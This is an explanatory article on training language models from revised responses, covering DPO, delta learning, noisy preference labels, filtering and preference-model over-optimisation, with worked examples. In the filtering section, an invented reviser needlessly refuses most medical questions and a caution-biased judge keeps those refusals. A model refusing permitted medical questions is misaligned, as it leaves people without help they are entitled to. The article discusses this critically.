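These studies also mostly concern problems with several steps, where a wrong final answer can follow many correct steps. If a revision instead makes a false factual statement, such as giving the wrong date for a treaty, it may contain no correct steps for the student to learn from.

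Harmful answers differ from wrong maths solutions because they all share the harmful behaviour. Wrong solutions to different problems usually contain different mistakes, so a student can learn the working they have in common. A well-organised guide to robbing a shop might teach a student to organise its answers, but it would also teach the student to help with robberies. None of the four studies tested harmful answers as training data. The nearest case is the set of solutions in which every step was wrong, all of which relied on made-up formulas. Training on them alone lowered Gemma-2-2B's MATH score from 12 to 8 percent.

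## What changes when the original and the revision are used as a pair?

A developer who keeps the original responses can mark each revision as preferred to its original and train a model on the contrast. The revisions then don't have to be better than what the model already writes. But the model may learn every difference between the two sets of responses, including those unrelated to quality.

### How DPO works

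Rafailov and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β*h*), where *h* = log [*p*(*y*₊ | *x*) / *p*₁(*y*₊ | *x*)] − log [*p*(*y*₋ | *x*) / *p*₁(*y*₋ | *x*)]

Here *p* is the student's probability and *p*₁ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. *h* measures how far training has shifted the student towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. At the start, *h* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the rejected one, *h* is log 4, or 1.39, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

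*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives this loss. Suppose each answer has a reward, and the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. If training penalizes moving away from the starting model, the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to *p*₁ · e^(reward/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(*p*/*p*₁) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when comparing two answers. The student's own probabilities can therefore replace the rewards, so the developer needs neither a separate preference model nor reinforcement learning.

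The loss depends only on which answer is preferred, so a revision that corrects a comma counts the same as one that removes a dangerous instruction. The loss can also fall while both answers become less likely, if the rejected answer's probability drops more.

### What the revisions have to beat

As noted earlier, SFT helps only if the revisions are better than the student's own answers. DPO moves the student towards the revisions and away from the originals. After a small natural-gradient step in the ideal setting described earlier, the change in the student's average quality is proportional to:

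- **for SFT,** the revisions' average minus the student's own average
- **for the first step of DPO,** the revisions' average minus the original responses' average, which is the mean gain

In the earlier example, where the originals average 5.00, the revisions 5.30 and the starting model 5.50, SFT makes the student worse, but the first DPO step raises it above 5.50. If the starting model wrote the originals, the two differences are equal, and SFT and DPO diverge only in later steps. The guarantee for DPO doesn't cover those later steps.

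### The delta learning study

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether pairs of weak answers can improve a stronger model. They started with UltraFeedback, a public set of ranked answers from many models, and removed every answer by a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the rest. In a second experiment, they paired the 8B model's own answers to 50,000 prompts with answers from the 3B model.

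| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on weaker models' preferred answers | 56.1 |
| DPO on the same answers, paired with worse ones | 64.5 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers preferred to the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers preferred to its own | 63.2 |

In the second experiment, the model improved by 0.4 points without training on any answers from a better model. That gain is small enough that chance might explain it, but reversing the pairs lowered the score by 0.7 points, as we would expect if the direction of the difference matters.

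A third experiment made the effect easier to see. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs with three headings in the preferred answer and two in the rejected one, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. With the preference reversed, it wrote 1.1, and with three headings in both answers, it wrote 6.1. No training answer in the DPO runs had more than three headings. The model had learned that more headings were better, and the pairs contained no example of too many.

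Geng and colleagues also tried the idea on the full training recipe of Tülu 3, an openly documented model. Tülu 3 had learned from answers by models with up to 72 billion parameters, which GPT-4o ranked at a cost of about $10,000. The researchers kept the same prompts and starting model, but took every preferred answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, so they needed no judge. The starting model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. It reached 63.0 with the original data and 63.4 with the weak pairs, although Qwen 2.5 3B averaged only 57.5.

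Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, the student's scores rose with the quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers, as judged by GPT-4o, until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a 1-to-5 scale. A reviser that changes little may not produce a gap that large. Two pairings made the student worse, and both used the 72-billion-parameter model's answers as the preferred ones and another strong model's as the rejected ones. In training, the student became less likely to produce either answer, and the researchers suspect that it was learning to avoid good answers.

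*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues instead that the quality of the preferred answers limits what DPO can achieve and that the rejected answers often matter less. Geng and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this. Their student improved less, to 59.3, when the preferred answers came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a much weaker model. But they found little further benefit once the preferred answers were about as good as the student's own.

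### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each feature of an input a weight. They assume the features are independent and normally distributed, and some perfect set of weights classifies every input correctly. A model's accuracy then depends only on the angle between its weights and the perfect ones.

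Two teachers label each input, and the student trains to prefer the stronger teacher's label. When the teachers agree, the student doesn't change. When they disagree, the average update points along the stronger teacher's weights minus the weaker teacher's, with both scaled to length 1. The stronger teacher is closer to perfect, so this difference points partly towards the perfect weights, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The student improves if

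(*a*₊ − *a*₋)(1 − *a*²) − *a* · *n* > 0

where *a*, *a*₊ and *a*₋ are the cosines of the angles that the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher make with the perfect weights. The term *n* measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. If it lines up strongly, training makes the student's existing faults worse.

With thousands of features, the errors of randomly chosen teachers rarely align with the student's. For a student that is 80 percent accurate and teachers that are 70 and 60 percent accurate, at least 90 percent of teacher pairs satisfy the condition once there are more than 2,000 features. Training also has to stop before the student learns the teachers' errors.

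A model and its reviser often share faults, so they aren't like a randomly chosen pair. But if the student itself supplies the rejected labels, the formula's condition holds for any teacher more accurate than the student, however much their errors overlap, as long as the student is better than chance. The risk is greater when other models wrote both answers and the revisions exaggerate a fault the student already has. The theorem also uses a simpler loss than DPO and a far simpler model, so it explains how delta learning can work but doesn't predict when it will.

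### Use in later models

*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open family of language models, reports an example of the situation that the hypothesis describes. Further SFT on reasoning by Qwen3 32B made the Olmo 3 reasoning model worse. The developers then paired the same kind of reasoning with much worse attempts by Qwen3 0.6B, on 200,000 prompts, and DPO on these pairs improved the model across many benchmarks. For a version that answers without long reasoning, they added pairs ranked by a judge, and the two kinds of data complemented each other.

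The method has sometimes lowered accuracy in other settings. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO to train a model on a public set of these Olmo pairs. The model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and its accuracy fell until the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among them. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7B search model's answers to those of a 3B version lowered its score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

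It is also unclear which difference between the paired solutions a student learns from. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on pairs of maths solutions from a single smaller model. Training it to prefer right solutions to wrong ones raised its average on maths tests from about 71.1 percent to 73.0, but training it to prefer wrong solutions to right ones also produced a gain. The smallest gain, to 71.9, came from pairs in which both solutions were wrong. The researchers infer that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. Since reversed pairs also helped, however, some of the gain may come simply from DPO on this kind of text.

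### Pairs in the wrong order

A developer who marks every revision as preferred will mislabel some pairs. In the invented batch, 750 pairs differ in quality, and the original is better in 150 of them, so the error rate *e* is 0.2. If the errors are random, correctly labelled pairs push the student towards better answers with weight 1 − *e*, and mislabelled pairs push it back with weight *e*. At the start of training, the expected signal is therefore 1 − 2*e* times as strong as with perfect labels, which is 0.6 here. The expected signal falls to zero when *e* is 0.5.

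This factor counts pairs and ignores how much the answers differ. If every pair in the invented batch were in the right order, the preferred answers would be better than the rejected ones by a total of 600 + 300 = 900 points. If every revision is preferred, the total is 600 − 300 = 300 points. Measured in quality, the signal shrinks to a third, because each bad revision subtracts its points from the total instead of adding them.

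Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two corrections for random flips. If *L* is the DPO loss for a pair as labelled and *L*′ is the loss with the labels swapped, the corrected losses are

conservative DPO (cDPO): (1 − *e*)*L* + *eL*′

robust DPO (rDPO): [(1 − *e*)*L* − *eL*′] / (1 − 2*e*)

With *e* = 0.2, the cDPO loss is 0.8*L* + 0.2*L*′. It is lowest when the student gives the labelled order a probability of 0.8, which discourages overconfidence. The rDPO loss is 1.33*L* − 0.33*L*′, and its average over random flips is exactly the loss for perfect labels. According to the researchers' bounds, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many pairs as DPO with perfect labels, or 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4. Angluin and Laird's result for classification contains the same factor.

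The researchers first used 10,000 pairs, with 40 percent of the labels flipped, to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They then trained two models on Anthropic's chat data. The true error rate in that data is unknown, and they set *e* to 0.1.

| Test | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, average sentiment score (0.99 with clean labels) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Chat, GPT-2 Large, improvement in win rate | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
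| Chat, Llama-2-7B, improvement in win rate | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

rDPO's full recovery on film reviews may not carry over to other data. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports tests of both corrections on a safety dataset with up to 30 percent of the labels flipped. Both slowed the decline in performance, but the drop was still noticeable at the higher flip rates.

Both also apply one error rate to every pair, whereas *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss in which the rate depends on the example. The difference matters when errors are systematic. If all 150 bad revisions in the invented batch are among the 200 medical questions, *e* is 0.75 for those questions and 0 for the rest. The factor 1 − 2*e* is −0.5 for the medical pairs, so they push the student towards worse answers. Using rDPO with the overall rate of 0.2 would make that push about 1.7 times as strong at the start of training.

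Real pairs can have error rates like these. In the Tülu experiment, GPT-4o chose the larger model's answer in 80.5 percent of pairs. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o's choices didn't improve the student, which averaged 62.9 instead of 63.4, though GPT-4o's labels contain mistakes too. On the reasoning questions in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, labels based on model size matched the answer key in only about 66 percent of the pairs where only one answer was correct, which would leave a third of the signal.

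### A higher mean or more wins

"Better on average" can mean that the revisions have higher mean quality, or that they beat the originals more often than they lose to them. The win rate is the share of untied pairs in which the revision is better. The table compares the original invented batch with two variations.

| Batch | Better | Equal | Worse | Mean gain | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
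| Original batch | 600 at +1 | 250 | 150 at −2 | +0.30 | 80% |
| Severe failures | 600 at +1 | 250 | 150 at −5 | −0.15 | 80% |
| Large improvements | 300 at +4 | 100 | 600 at −1 | +0.60 | 33% |

An evaluation that reports only wins and losses can't distinguish the first two batches. Yet an ideal student that imitated the revisions would improve if trained on the first batch and get worse if trained on the second. The first step of DPO would have the same effect if the developer marked every revision as preferred, because whether that step helps depends on the mean gain.

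The win rate matters more if a judge decides which answer in each pair is better. Suppose the student can't predict from the prompt which revisions will succeed, and can only learn to write more like the revisions or more like the originals. If a few revisions are large improvements but the judge prefers the original in two thirds of untied pairs, the student learns to write like the originals and loses the occasional big gain. If a few revisions fail severely but the judge usually prefers the revision, the student learns to write like the revisions, which are worse on average.

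### Length, tone and other incidental differences

The bold headings show a risk of training on revisions as pairs. If the revisions are a little longer than the originals, SFT teaches the student to write answers about as long as the revisions. DPO can teach it that longer is better, so that its answers become much longer than the revisions, because the DPO loss keeps falling as the student favors the revision over the original more strongly. Hugging Face's experiment with sarcastic refusals may be an example, since its model became far too sarcastic only after DPO.

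Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well a single feature, such as a bulleted list, separates preferred answers from rejected ones. If the feature appears in a share *s*₊ of preferred answers and *s*₋ of rejected ones, someone who guesses from that feature alone will be right with probability

1/2 + |*s*₊ − *s*₋| / 2

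Their proof assumes that the two answers are independent. A revision depends on its original, but the formula holds without that assumption. Suppose 70 percent of revisions contain a warning and 20 percent of originals do. Picking the answer with the warning, and guessing when both or neither has one, then identifies the revision 75 percent of the time. In the invented batch, picking the better answer, and guessing when the two are equal, identifies it 72.5 percent of the time, so the warning would be a more reliable guide to the labels than quality is.

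The researchers measured such differences in pairs from two fixed models. Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82 percent of pairs, while the preferred answers in a judge-ranked set from many models were longer in 55 percent. Answers from two Olmo models were almost the same length. They also trained a classifier to tell preferred from rejected answers to school maths problems using only formatting, such as bold text and hash signs, and it separated one set of pairs perfectly.

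The students trained on these fixed pairs did poorly. Judge-ranked data raised a small Olmo model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, whereas the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. This seems to conflict with the Tülu result, though the two studies mostly used different students and generators. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so they haven't shown that style caused the poor results. Drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge for each pair, improved the average score for three of four students, but not to the level reached with the judge-ranked data.

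Self-revision normally has the same structure as their fixed pairs, in which one process writes every rejected answer and another writes every preferred one. When a developer checks the revisions for padding and stock phrases, the formula can show which of these features distinguish them from the originals.

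## How much does filtering help, and how good must the filter be?

Curci and colleagues' student models learned more from pairs that a judge had ranked than from pairs labelled by which model wrote each answer. A developer can also improve SFT by using a judge to remove bad revisions before training. But every filter lets some bad revisions through and throws away some good ones, and it may let through one kind of error more often than others. Whether a filter is good enough depends on how often it makes these mistakes and on how bad the revisions are to begin with.

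### What can serve as a filter?

The strongest filters compare an answer with something outside the model, such as an answer key or a unit test, so the result doesn't depend on how confident the answer sounds. But these filters check only part of the answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning can pass, and a program can pass its tests but fail on other inputs.

Most requests have no answer key. For these, a developer can filter with a preference model or with a judging model that applies written criteria. *3DCodeFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents that write code for 3D scenes, filtered the agents' attempts with a list of criteria. Humans judged 87.2 percent of the rejected attempts to be defective, and the filter caught 91.1 percent of the attempts that humans judged defective.

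The weakest filter is usually the model's own judgement. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small model trained to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix, a set of numbers that a program can check. The model's single answer was right, to within 1 percent, for 20.2 percent of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right for 60.4 percent of matrices. But the model could not reliably pick out a right answer, and the candidate to which it gave the highest probability was right for only 19.2 percent.

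### Rules for choosing what to keep

The developer also needs a rule for turning judgements into a training set. The simplest rule keeps every revision that scores above a fixed mark. Answers to easy prompts tend to score higher, so this rule can remove most of the hard prompts. It can also keep a revision that scores lower than the original, such as an 8 when the original scored 9.

Requiring the revision to outscore the original prevents that. With a perfect judge, this rule would keep 600 revisions from the invented batch, with a mean gain of 1.00. But it would drop all 250 ties, including any where both answers were excellent.

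A developer who wants to keep every prompt can train on the original whenever the judge prefers it to the revision. In the invented batch, a perfect judge would then select 850 revisions and 150 originals, with a mean gain of 0.60 over all 1,000 prompts. That mean is lower than for the 600 winning revisions alone, but the training set still covers every kind of question.

The developer can also generate several revisions per prompt and keep the best. Suppose each revision independently has a 60 percent chance of being better than the original, a 25 percent chance of being equal and a 15 percent chance of being worse. With four revisions and a perfect judge, at least one is better 97 percent of the time, and the mean gain rises from 0.30 to 0.97. If the reviser always fails on the same 150 of 1,000 prompts, all four revisions for those prompts are worse than the original. The mean gain then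 rises only to about 0.54, even if results on the other 850 prompts still vary at random.

Keeping only the top-scoring answers also makes the data less varied, because those answers tend to resemble each other. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work by Ferbach and others in which repeated selection by reward eventually leaves only the highest-scoring kinds of output. When Yi and colleagues filtered generated images of handwritten digits, they kept the top 10 percent for each digit separately, because the easiest digits would otherwise have dominated. A developer could similarly filter revisions within each subject.

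Rewriting unsuitable answers can improve a model more than discarding them. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) describes training a 9-billion-parameter student model to plan a robot's actions from a teacher's responses, some of which relied on memories that the student didn't have. Leaving out those responses raised the success rate from 18.1 to 55.2 percent. Rewriting them instead, and keeping the rewrites that a judge accepted, raised it to 64.6 percent. The dataset with rewrites was larger, so the student also trained for longer, but after a similar number of training steps its success rate was still about 5 points higher than with the responses left out.

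### Filtering the invented batch

Suppose a filter keeps 80 percent of the better revisions in the invented batch, 50 percent of the equal ones and 20 percent of the worse ones. That leaves 635 revisions, of which 480 are better, 125 equal and 30 worse. The share of worse revisions falls from 15 to 4.7 percent. The total change in quality is 480 − 60 = 420, so the mean gain rises from 0.30 to 420 / 635, or 0.66. This is close to the 0.71 from a perfect judge that drops only the worse revisions, although the imperfect filter discards 120 better ones.

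A filter that keeps half of each kind discards half the data, and the remaining 500 revisions have the same mean gain as before. This could happen if a judge chose revisions for something unrelated to their quality, such as tidy headings.

A filter can also select for a systematic error. In one version of the batch, the reviser needlessly refused 150 of the 200 medical questions. Suppose a judge biased toward caution keeps 80 percent of these refusals but only 20 percent of the 50 useful medical answers. On other questions, it keeps 80 percent of the better revisions and half of the equal ones, as the first filter did.

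| Filter | Revisions kept | Share that are worse | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 15% | 0.30 |
| Perfect judge that drops only worse revisions | 850 | 0% | 0.71 |
| Keeps 80% of better, 50% of equal, 20% of worse | 635 | 4.7% | 0.66 |
| Keeps half of each kind | 500 | 15% | 0.30 |
| Prefers refusals of medical questions | 695 | 17% | 0.30 |

The cautious judge leaves the overall mean gain unchanged but raises the share of refusals among the medical examples from 75 to 92 percent. The mean gain on medical questions falls from −1.25 to −1.77, although by the judge's own scores the medical data would appear to have improved.

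### How accurate must the filter be?

Feng and colleagues derive a threshold for yes-or-no classification. Let *p* be the share of training labels that are wrong, φ the share of right labels that the filter keeps, and ψ the share of wrong labels that it keeps. Right labels outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if (1 − *p*)φ is greater than *p*ψ, which means

*p* < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

They prove that, with unlimited data, a linear classifier trained on the filtered labels becomes perfectly accurate if *p* is below this threshold and gets everything wrong if *p* is above it. Without a filter, φ and ψ are both 1, so the threshold is one half, as in Angluin and Laird's work. With φ at 0.8 and ψ at 0.2, it rises to 0.8. The threshold depends only on the ratio of φ to ψ, so a filter that kept 8 percent of right labels and 2 percent of wrong ones would have the same threshold but need ten times as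 much raw data.

The theorem assumes that the filter treats each example independently, and the simple version above also assumes that the filter is equally accurate on both classes. With limited data, the switch from right to wrong is less abrupt. In one of the researchers' simulations with a weak filter, training on about 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on more.

For revisions, the formula must also include how much harm a failure does. If each failure costs twice what an improvement gains, the mean gain is positive when failures make up less than 1 / (1 + 2ψ/φ) of the revisions that differ from their originals in quality. This limit is one third without a filter and two thirds with the 80-and-20 filter. For example, a batch of 400 better and 400 worse revisions has a mean gain of −0.50. The filter would leave 320 better and 80 worse, raising the mean gain to +0.40.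 A good enough filter can therefore make a batch of revisions useful even if they are worse on average than their originals.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea by training new models on the eigenvalue model's answers. They used filters that kept every right answer and a chosen share of wrong ones. Without filtering, a new model trained on 10 million answers did worse than the model that had written them. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the old one when the threshold formula gave about 0.65, with a filter that still let through 54 percent of the wrong answers.

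The researchers describe 0.65 as close to the old model's error rate, but that model was wrong about 80 percent of the time, so the formula would have required a better filter. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that eigenvalues can be wrong in many ways, whereas a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

A second experiment showed that a better writer isn't always a better filter. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to summarise news articles, had it summarise many more, and trained a fresh copy on selected summaries. They compared several ways of selecting:

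- **Overlap with the human summary.** Training on the top 12.5 percent by this measure gave better results than training on every human-written summary.
- **Llama-2's own probabilities.** Keeping the summaries that Llama-2 found most predictable gave a student that beat the original summariser.
- **Llama-3's probabilities.** A fine-tuned Llama-3 model wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections were about as useful as random ones.

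Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 chose summaries a copy of itself could easily learn from. Their threshold, generalised to similarity scores, predicted which selections would work best. A developer can estimate this threshold before training, but only from examples whose quality is already known.

### What a biased filter teaches

Feng and colleagues' formula measures how many errors get through the filter. Yi and colleagues study a filter that is wrong in a consistent direction. Their main results concern linear regression, where a model estimates numerical weights. The model generates examples, and the filter accepts those close enough to what the filter's own weights would predict. Training on the accepted examples pulls the model towards the filter's weights, which reduces random error but adds the filter's bias. One round helps if the reduction in random error is larger than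 the added bias and the filter accepts enough examples.

A simplified example with invented figures shows the trade-off. The true weight is 0, the filter's weight is 0.2, and the model's estimate starts with no bias and a variance of 0.04. The example assumes unlimited data and that each round of filtering and retraining moves the model's estimate halfway towards the filter's weight.

| Rounds | Variance | Squared bias | Expected squared error |
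|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Many | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The first round halves the error, but further rounds undo the gain. If the filter's weight were 0.4 instead, even the first round would raise the error, to 0.05. Yi and colleagues prove that the model converges to the filter's weights as the amount of accepted data grows. A stricter filter makes the model converge to the same weights faster.

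The theory assumes one correct set of weights and a filter that already has some information about it. Good text has no single correct version, so the result is at most a guide for language models. In the digit experiment, an image generator trained on only 500 real digits improved over 40 rounds when the filter had been trained on 60,000 real digits. Filters trained on fewer real images led to smaller gains, and sometimes to worse images than at the start.

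### When is it better to keep less data?

Some developers also remove correct examples, keeping only a small set of hard ones. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, work out when this helps. They again study a linear yes-or-no classifier, with labels from a possibly faulty source and a filter that ranks examples by difficulty. Keeping only hard examples gave the lowest error when the labels were good and the data were plentiful. Otherwise, keeping everything was best.

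If a developer has to discard a fixed share of a large dataset and has an excellent filter, in theory it is better to keep hard examples when the labels are good and easy examples when they are poor. The researchers found the same reversal with photographs. They trained an image classifier on correct labels, then used it both to label images and to select which ones to train on. Keeping easy examples worked better when the classifier had been trained on 160,000 images, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had been trained on 1.2 million.

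Dohmatob and colleagues also use the theory to explain earlier results in mathematics, where the evidence is weaker. A model trained on 1,000 selected problems scored 56.7 percent on AIME 2024, while one trained on the full pool of 59,000 scored 53.3 percent, a difference of one problem on the 30-problem competition. On the hardest questions, scores generally rose with more data, from 28.4 percent with 1,000 examples to 64.9 percent with a million, though those examples came from different datasets.

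Under this theory, keeping more data is better when a developer has a small batch of unreliable revisions. The developer then has good reason to remove wrong answers, but little reason to remove correct ones for being too easy.

### Filtered and unfiltered data in experiments

He and colleagues found that removing wrong revisions added about 10 points on Countdown. Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, ran a similar test on open-ended instructions, which have no answer key. GPT-4o mini answered 10,000 instructions, then revised each answer using notes on the strengths of a carefully chosen answer to a related instruction. It then compared each revision with its original and judged about 5,000 of the revisions to be better.

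The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different versions of the data. The table shows how often a judging model preferred each fine-tuned model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after a correction for length.

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.9% |
| 10,000 unrevised answers | 39.0% |
| 10,000 revisions, unfiltered | 44.0% |
| 4,000 revisions that outscored their originals | 42.6% |

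The filtered revisions did better than random subsets of the same size, so the judge was picking out something useful. But they did no better than the full set, and the small difference between the two could be chance, since the standard error was about 1.7 points.

Mehri and colleagues suggest that the student could still learn from the rejected revisions. The judge compared each revision with GPT-4o mini's first answer, but the student was a weaker model, so a revision that failed to improve on that answer could still be much better than anything the student would have written. Requiring revisions to beat the originals may therefore be too strict when the reviser is stronger than the student.

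Filtering helped more in *3DCodeFactory*. On a test of building 3D scenes, Qwen3.8-27B scored 53.0 before fine-tuning, 63.9 after training on unfiltered attempts and 70.1 after training on filtered ones. Filtering raised the average score on three tests by 3.1 points for this model and 7.1 for a 9-billion-parameter one. If half of the raw attempts were defective, the filter's measured accuracy implies that it kept 87 percent of the sound ones and 9 percent of the defective ones. Feng and colleagues' threshold would then be about 0.91.

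Filtering by the model's own judgement can also help. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 4 E2B, a small open-weight model, wrote its own questions and answers. A consistency check kept a question only if the model reached the same answer again in a fresh attempt and after rewording the question. A second filter dropped questions that the model already answered correctly every time, judged by its own answer key. Training used on-policy self-distillation, with the generated answer given to the teacher as a hint. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, rose from 37.5 percent to 42.7 percent without filters, 45.4 percent with the consistency check and 47.7 percent with both filters.

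SFT on the generated answers gained much less, scoring 38.3 percent with the filters and 38.8 without them. In another test, the researchers turned off the filters and deliberately replaced some answers with wrong ones. SFT scored 38.1 percent with a quarter of the answers replaced, 35.4 with half and 33.1 with three quarters. It therefore fell below the untrained model at some point between a quarter and half replaced, not counting any answers that were already wrong. Self-distillation still scored 40.8 with three quarters replaced, perhaps because its teacher could partly ignore a bad hint. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that a consistency check accepts any error that the model makes every time.

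### A reviser that learned when to leave an answer alone

A developer can also try to prevent bad revisions instead of removing them afterwards. In *Self-Evolution Fine-Tuning for Policy Optimization*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a reviser to decide whether an answer needed changing. They used Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt.

1. They trained a preliminary reviser on 30 percent of the data to turn a lower-ranked answer into the top-ranked one. It improved weak answers but often damaged strong ones.
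2. They ran this reviser on the rest of the data. A preference model called Starling scored each answer before and after revision.
3. They labelled each answer according to the change in its score. A rise of more than 1.0 meant "major revise", a rise between 0.3 and 1.0 usually meant "minor revise", and anything lower usually meant "no revise".
4. They continued training the reviser to write the label first and then the answer.

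In one example, the original answer described Patsy Cline only as a country singer who also sang some standards. The revision compared her with Aretha Franklin and suggested similar singers. This raised the score from −0.59 to 5.84, so the label was "major revise".

The table shows the average change in score for revisers based on a 7-billion-parameter model. The scores come from a preference model that the researchers hadn't used to assign labels. The second reviser, based on an earlier method called Aligner, always revised and had access to the same training data as the adaptive one.

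| Original answer | Preliminary reviser | Aligner | Adaptive reviser | Share labelled "no revise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | −0.52 | −0.52 | +0.07 | 76% |
| Middle-ranked | +0.47 | +0.59 | +0.61 | 44% |
| Lowest-ranked | +3.28 | +3.47 | +3.20 | 10% |
| Average of all seven ranks | +0.88 | +0.97 | +1.07 | 43% |

The adaptive reviser did slightly worse on the weakest answers because it sometimes left a bad answer alone, but it gained more by protecting the best ones. Aligner damaged the best answers as much as the preliminary reviser did, so extra training data can't explain the difference. The adaptive reviser was still far from reliable on strong answers. When it changed a top-ranked answer, it improved it only 55.7 percent of the time.

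Chen and colleagues then used a 32-billion-parameter version of the reviser to train Zephyr-7B, a small chat model. Its MT-Bench score rose from 6.33 to 6.89 after SFT on revisions of its own answers, and to 7.32 after further SFT on revisions of a larger model's answers. Training only on the larger model's answers gave 7.06 without revision and 7.11 with it, so revising those answers made almost no difference. The researchers didn't train a student on revisions from a reviser that always made changes, so their results show that the "no revise" label improved the revisions, but not whether it improved the student.

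### Over-optimising a preference model

A preference model's score is only an estimate of quality. If a developer picks the highest-scoring revision from a large number, the preference model probably overrates it. Over-optimisation happens when the developer selects so strongly for the score that true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

Suppose 1 percent of revisions contain padding that a preference model overrates, so they score 5 although their true quality is −1. The preference model scores all other revisions correctly, and their quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer generates several revisions per prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

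| Revisions per prompt | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 2.25 | 1.36 |
| 64 | 3.60 | 0.76 |
| 256 | 4.83 | −0.71 |

With 16 revisions per prompt, selection works well because it picks a padded revision only 15 percent of the time. With 256, it picks a padded one 92 percent of the time, and the chosen revisions are worse than unselected ones. The score rises at every step, so it can't be used to detect this decline in quality.

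The usual remedy is to score the chosen revisions with a model that played no part in choosing them. If that model doesn't also give padding high scores, its average score will start to fall somewhere after 16 revisions. Chen and colleagues ran a check of this kind. Their labels came from Starling, but the adaptive reviser also improved answers of every rank according to three other preference models. Experiments that select and test with the same measure lack this protection. In Feng and colleagues' news experiment, the best selection rule used word overlap with human summaries, and so did the final test. The results therefore can't show whether the summaries also improved in ways that word overlap misses.

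A second preference model helps only if it makes different errors from the first, and two models trained on similar comparisons may both reward padding. The second model also becomes less independent each time the developer uses its scores to choose a filter or threshold. The final check therefore needs a judge that did not influence those choices, such as a person reading a random sample.

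## How can a spot check show whether a batch of revisions is good enough?

A person can estimate how good a whole batch of revisions is by reading a random sample of it. The sample should come from the batch the developer plans to use, after any filtering, so that the estimate includes errors the filter missed. Each item in the sample pairs an original response with its revision.

### Estimating the mean gain

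1. Draw prompts at random. If the batch has several revisions per prompt, draw whole prompts, because revisions of the same prompt tend to fail together.
2. Delete phrases such as "here is a revised response". They would give away which answer is which, and they don't belong in the training data anyway.
3. Show the judge both answers in random order, without labels.
4. Have the judge record which answer is better and by how much, on a fixed scale. A count of wins alone can hide a few severe failures.
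5. Look up which answer was the revision, and work out each pair's gain.

With *n* pairs, the mean gain of the batch has a 95 percent interval of

average gain ± 1.96 · *s* / √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the gains. In the invented batch, the average squared gain is 1.20 and the mean gain is 0.30, so *s* is √(1.20 − 0.09), or about 1.05. If 200 checked pairs average 0.30, the interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.45. That is just above the break-even gain of 0.14 in the earlier example.

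Random mistakes by the judge widen the interval but don't shift it. If these mistakes have a standard deviation of 1, the margin grows from 0.15 to 0.20.

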